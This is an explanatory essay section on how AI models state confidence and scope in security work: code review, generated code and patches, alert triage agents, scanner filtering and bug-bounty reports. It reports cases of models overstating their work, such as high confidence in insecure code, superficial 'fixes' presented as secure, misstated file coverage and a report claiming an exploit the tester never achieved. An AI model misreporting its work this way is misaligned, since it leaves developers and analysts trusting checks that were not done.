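Many security answers also report that something is absent. "I found no vulnerabilities" may mean that the code is safe, or that the model looked in the wrong place. Suppose one in five changes to a program contains a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds 80% of the flaws in the code it reads. If d is the chance that the review finds an existing flaw, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean result is

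0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

| Share of the relevant code read | Chance of finding an existing flaw (d) | Chance of a flaw after "none found" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 5% |
| Half | 40% | 13% |
| None | 0% | 20% |

These numbers are invented and based on the assumptions that a flaw is equally likely anywhere in the code and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. But a reader who sees only "none found" can't tell which row applies.

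The two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a false alarm takes up somebody's time, while a missed vulnerability can lead to stolen data or let an attacker run programs on the server. A small chance of a serious flaw can therefore justify a check. But a security team that follows up every faint doubt may not have time for the serious ones.

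### What a clean code review should state

Suppose a developer asks a model to review a change that lets customers upload profile pictures. The model can see the four files in the change but not the web server's settings. A vague answer would be: "I found no security issues. No code is ever completely secure, so consider a professional audit."

A scoped version would read, "I read the four files in this change and found no missing login checks, unsafe file names or ways to overwrite another customer's picture. I didn't read the image-resizing library or check it for known vulnerabilities, and I haven't run any of the code. These files don't limit upload size, so someone could fill your disk unless the web server sets a limit. I'd check that setting before you release this."

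This answer states which files the model read, which classes of weakness it looked for and what it didn't run. It also identifies the gap most likely to matter and explains how the developer can close it. A list of everything the model didn't check would be endless, so the answer should include only gaps that could hide a serious flaw.

A model's statement of what it checked can be wrong. For example, it might list a file as read when the model saw only the first half. If the model works through software that logs its actions, the software can use that log to list the files opened and the commands run. This list is more reliable than the model's account, but it doesn't show how carefully the model looked for each weakness.

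Security staff ask for similar information from human analysts. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about reports on security alerts. The practitioners wanted a clear conclusion, the assumptions and constraints behind it, and a link from the evidence to the conclusion that a third party could check. They also wanted the report to make clear what the analyst had examined and where the analyst's responsibility ended. One practitioner said that a report loses credibility if it doesn't explain why an alert is a false positive.

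Judging whether a report meets these standards is harder. A practitioner and one of the researchers separately applied the checklist to ten real reports. They agreed on more than 60% of the items, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what counts as a clear scope.

### Confidence in generated code

Siddiq and colleagues asked three models to write Python programs and, in a separate request, to estimate their confidence that each program was secure. They used 100 tasks, each designed to invite a particular kind of vulnerability, and generated 12,000 programs with each model. A program counted as secure only if it did its job in functional tests and resisted a known attack.

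They summarise the most dangerous errors with the False Trust rate, the share of all programs that are insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 80%:

False Trust = (programs with p ≥ 0.8 and y = 0) / n

Here y is 1 for a secure program and 0 for any other.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 35.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| Also resisted the attack | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
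| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| False Trust rate | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| Insecure share of high-confidence programs, at least | 71% | 51% | 86% |

The last row doesn't appear in the paper but follows from its figures. In 33.9% of all cases, GPT-4o-mini wrote an insecure program and gave it high confidence. Only 14.0% of its programs were secure, so even if it had high confidence in all of them, at least 33.9 / (33.9 + 14.0) = 71% of its high-confidence programs were insecure.

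The False Trust rate is easy to misread. The paper's discussion puts the chance that a high-confidence program from GPT-4o-mini is insecure at about 33%, but the true figure is at least twice as high. A later experiment in the paper reports a False Trust rate of 95.8% for a set in which 93.1% of programs were insecure. If the rate were a share of all programs, it could not exceed 93.1%, so the researchers must have used a different denominator there.

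### How much of the overconfidence is real

Some of the measured overconfidence comes from the mismatch described earlier. The researchers asked each model to assume that its program worked, then counted broken programs as insecure. They also report results for working programs alone, which come closer to the question that the models answered:

| | All programs (ECE) | Working programs only (ECE) | Programs excluded |
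|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.29 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.29 | 86% |

About a third of the error disappears, so the mismatch matters, but the remaining error is still large. The attack succeeded against more than half of each model's working programs.

The size of the error is also uncertain, although the models' overconfidence is well supported. The paper gives two sets of results for the same models, tasks and method of asking. The second set has calibration errors of 0.41, 0.16 and 0.24, and False Trust rates of 16.9%, 9.6% and 9.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the False Trust rate is 38% in the first set and 9% in the second, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

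Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the models judged security better than they judged whether their code worked, because calibration error was lower for security in both sets of results. A simpler explanation is that the models were less confident about security. GPT-4o-mini's figures imply an average confidence of a little over 90% that its programs worked, and between 54% and 60% that they were secure. Since most of its programs didn't work and most were insecure, the lower confidence was bound to be closer to the truth. To show that the models judged security better, the researchers would need to find that confidence was higher for secure programs than for insecure ones.

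In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before giving its confidence. At the highest randomness setting, its calibration error fell to about 0.07 and its False Trust rate fell to 0.9%. But its Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 a forecaster would have scored by giving every program a 12% chance of being secure. The model probably gave low confidence to nearly every program, which is much like putting a warning on all of them. The method is not a dependable fix, because its calibration error was 0.55 at the lowest randomness setting.

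Two of the three models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old, and they were small and inexpensive even when they were new. Current models may be much better at writing secure code and judging it.

### Fixes to existing projects

The same models did worse on 125 tasks from real software projects. Each model received a description of a published vulnerability and relevant parts of the project, then wrote a fix. The patched project had to build, pass its tests and block the known attack.

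In 70% to 83% of all cases, the models gave a fix at least 80% confidence and the fix failed. For GPT-4o-mini, 83.6% of fixes failed, and 83.2% of all fixes failed despite high confidence. Reviewing only its low-confidence fixes would have caught almost none of the failures.

Many of these failures had little to do with security, because a fix that didn't build counted as insecure. Build failures account for 82% of the rise in calibration error for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Among fixes that did build, calibration error was still about 0.5 for all three models. For GPT-4o-mini, this is only slightly worse than its 0.46 on the self-contained tasks.

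The caveat "I haven't built this or run your tests" would have covered the most common problem. It would fit every one of these fixes, so it couldn't help a reader choose which to check first. But it is true, and it gives the developer a reason to run a quick test that would catch many of the failures. A model with tools to build the project could report the result instead.

Siddiq and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could trigger an automatic repair. They adjusted the confidence scores using known results, selected programs with a score below 50%, and asked the models to fix them, with up to three attempts each. At most 2.4% of the selected programs became secure. No repair succeeded when it required replacing an unsafe function, because the models kept the function and added superficial checks around it.

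Gemini 2.0 Flash became more confident after the attempted repairs, but its code was no more secure. Its share of secure programs stayed at 15.5%, while its calibration error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Because so few programs were secure, an error that large must come mostly from overconfidence. A model's claim that it has fixed a vulnerability therefore needs testing, just like its original claim that the code was secure.

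### Threat-intelligence reports

Security teams also use models to read threat-intelligence reports, which describe who attacked other organisations, how they got in and which known vulnerabilities they used, so that readers can decide what to fix first. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 of these reports, averaging about 3,000 words each.

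Without examples in the prompt, the models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities the attackers had used, but about three in ten of the vulnerabilities they listed were wrong. The researchers attribute such errors partly to other information in the reports, like vulnerabilities the same group used in an earlier attack. In one example, a model extracted everything correctly from a single paragraph, but listed extra groups and dates when given the full report.

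Confidence was measured from token probabilities, and only for GPT-4o. The model's calibration error was 0.16 for the attackers' name, 0.25 for the campaign (the name and start date together) and 0.28 for the vulnerabilities. When GPT-4o answered from memory about a named group, the error ranged from 0.13 to 0.47, depending on the type of fact.

Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident, but calibration error alone can't show this because it doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low. Software that accepts only high-confidence results might report the wrong attacker if the model is overconfident, or discard a vulnerability that the organisation needs to fix if the model is underconfident.

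After further training on labelled examples, GPT-4o failed to recall any of the vulnerabilities that the groups had exploited, and its calibration error was 0.91, so it must have been very confident in wrong answers. The training also raised calibration error for most other types of fact, so it didn't reliably make the model's confidence more trustworthy.

The paper's figures for the method of attack also look wrong. It reports a calibration error of 0.13 and a Brier score of 0.46, but with ordinary narrow bins and right-or-wrong outcomes, a calibration error of 0.13 would allow a Brier score of at most about 0.35. The two figures probably come from different ways of counting the answers, so neither is a good basis for choosing a confidence threshold.

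The researchers also tested consistency by running each task ten times, with settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible. Their intervals for precision and recall were at most 2 percentage points wide when the models read a report, and at most 6 when they answered from memory. These intervals describe overall scores, so they can miss changes in individual answers. If a model replaces one correct vulnerability with another on a second run, its recall stays the same, but the security team gets a different list of things to fix. Comparing the answers report by report would be a better test.

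These models are long out of date, but the reports are still difficult. One report, on a campaign by a group called APT37, has some wording that points to a link in a deceptive email and other wording that suggests an unknown method. An analyst couldn't see this conflict from a confidence of 60%. If the caveat quoted both passages, the analyst could read them in context and settle the question.

### Alerts closed because a search found nothing

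Organisations monitor their networks with software that raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts are harmless, so somebody has to decide which to close and which to send to an analyst. If they close an alert about a real threat, it may never get another look.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 this task, using 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of which came from an attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding. Across five common ways of organising its work, it missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

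An empty search often preceded a missed attack. Using a method that alternates between reasoning and searching, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did. The searches may have come back empty only because the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

Across the study's five methods, the model closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks, compared with 18.0% of all alerts. An alert closed after empty searches was therefore about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, so the empty results were little evidence that an alert was harmless. This matches the bottom row of the table at the start of this section.

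Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions and reversed 79 correct ones, usually without finding any new records. A second method corrected 25 and reversed 132.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. One agent searches the logs, proposes a decision, and gives a confidence score for how strongly the evidence supports it. A second agent sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the decision or asks for more searching. A search that finds nothing counts as an unresolved gap unless the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert.

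In one case, the first agent was 95% confident that seven logins to one email account within three minutes were an attack. The second agent objected that the log contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The third agent correctly closed the alert. The first two agents had both given specific reasons, but only the second considered what was missing from the log.

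AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

AIDA's expressions of doubt were less useful than these results suggest. The second agent rated the strength of its objection to the first agent's proposal from 0 to 1. The rating was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the final decision overturned the proposal, and all 31 reversals were correct. But it was 0.2 or lower in every other case, including all 19 alerts that AIDA got wrong. An analyst who rechecked only the closed alerts with strong objections would have found none of the seven missed attacks.

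The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same set of recordings. In a second scenario with different attacks, which is better evidence, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

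The extra agents may not explain most of the gain. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. The first agent is already instructed to treat an empty search as a gap, and this instruction may produce much of the gain with about a fifth of the computation.

### Stated confidence as a condition for closing alerts

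Another approach lets a model close an alert only when its stated confidence is high. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network, where software had already combined weak signals into alerts. Gemini 4 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then decided which alerts an analyst should see.

| | False alarms per day | Detected attacks lost |
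|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite, with the confidence rule | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms but lost 31% to 44% of the attacks. An attack counted as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

The confidence rule let Flash-Lite close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident that the activity was harmless and the earlier software had not given the alert a very high risk score. This kept six attacks from being missed. The other 11 were still missed, so Flash-Lite must have wrongly closed every alert about them with at least 90% confidence.

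A confidence threshold can't separate good decisions from bad ones if the model always states the same confidence. Canale trained a small open model to sort alerts, using example answers that all had a confidence of 0.9. The model then stated 0.9 every time, so a threshold of 0.9 let every decision through. He suggests leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and calculating it from the probability of the model's verdict, but he didn't test this.

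Limiting which alerts the model could decide was a more effective safeguard. In Canale's full system, the most serious alerts went straight to analysts. Gemini 4's decisions affected only 25 of the 127 detected attacks, and it lost none of them. In three new simulations, it lost four of 23. The system still used the model's stated confidence, but most attacks no longer depended on it. These results come from one researcher's simulations, in which every system kept complete logs, so a real network would probably be harder.

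### Filtering false alarms from code scanners

Code scanners search source code for risky patterns without running it, and produce many false alarms. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested whether language models could filter out these false alarms. They ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which are safe. At least one scanner flagged over 92% of the safe programs. The best combination of model and software for exploring the code reduced that share to 6.3%.

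One of these programs stores two values under different names, one typed by a user and the other fixed in the code, and then puts the fixed value into a system command. Two scanners didn't track which value the program retrieved, so they warned that a user could control the command. A model that dismissed the warning could give a useful reason by naming the line where the program retrieves the fixed value, which a developer could confirm in seconds. If the model said only "This appears to be a false positive", the developer would have to repeat the analysis.

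Filtering out warnings can also hide real vulnerabilities. On more recent C and C++ code, Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms when it could move through the project's files, compared with 36.4% with ordinary prompting. But 4.5% of the warnings it dismissed, about one in 22, were real vulnerabilities. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an attacker could do with those vulnerabilities and whether anyone reviews the dismissed warnings.

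Most of the remaining errors on the OWASP programs involved cryptography and security policy, while the models reliably handled attacks such as SQL injection. The filter could therefore mark its dismissals of cryptography warnings as less reliable and keep those warnings for a person to check. This rule would need updating for each model, because Xiong and Zhang found that the benefits varied a lot between models, with DeepSeek Chat doing best without the extra software.

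### The work of checking reports

A model can also produce false reports that other people have to check. Many software projects invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and some pay rewards called bug bounties. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the problem of well-written reports of flaws that don't exist. A clear, well-organised report used to be a reasonable sign that its author had done careful work. Models can produce one without testing anything, so recipients have to check the substance every time.

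The best-known case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. According to Ding and colleagues, by mid-2025 about 20% of the reports to its bug bounty programme were low-quality AI output, and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the programme would end, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports. AI can't account for the whole problem, because about three quarters of the reports were neither valid nor identified as AI output.

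Maintainers who receive a vulnerability report written with AI help need to know whether the author reproduced the flaw, on which version of the program, and which steps the author only inferred from reading the code. Adding general warnings such as "AI helped write this report, so please verify it" wouldn't help much, because they leave all the checking to the maintainers. "I haven't reproduced this" would at least let a busy maintainer put the report lower in the queue.

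A controlled experiment shows how the workload can grow even when AI assistance is useful. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 40 people look for weaknesses in a test network they had permission to attack. Half could use Claude Code, a programming agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other half had no access to language models. Each person had eight hours, and experts then checked every finding in their reports.

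| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Findings to check | 139 | 411 |
| Accepted | 112 | 306 |
| Rejected | 27 (19%) | 105 (26%) |
| Findings checked per accepted one | 1.24 | 1.34 |

The paper gives both totals of findings to check and the 25.5% rejection rate for the AI group. The other figures follow from these and from the average number of accepted findings per person. AI assistance nearly tripled both the accepted findings and the findings that experts had to check. Rejected findings almost quadrupled, but the amount of checking per accepted finding rose by only about 8%. This is probably worthwhile for the network's owner if enough experts are available. Otherwise, real vulnerabilities may go unread among findings that would be rejected.

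The experts rejected some findings that were true but merely extended another one, such as copying more data through access the tester had already reported. But some reports contained serious errors. One named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords, which could have led the owner to waste time securing it.

Evidence for a single finding was often scattered across several of the 2,250 files and logs from the AI-assisted sessions. Yu and colleagues recommend that tools link each finding to the actions and results that support it. Such links would help reviewers more than a confidence score, because reviewers must confirm what happened before accepting a finding.

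Two of the reports described the same suspected flaw in a password-reset feature. In one, the model wrote that an attacker could take over accounts, although the tester had never reset a password or logged in as someone else. In the other, the tester told the model to state that they had not completed the full exploit, and the final report did. The second report gives the network's owner a reason to investigate the feature and shows which step still needs testing.
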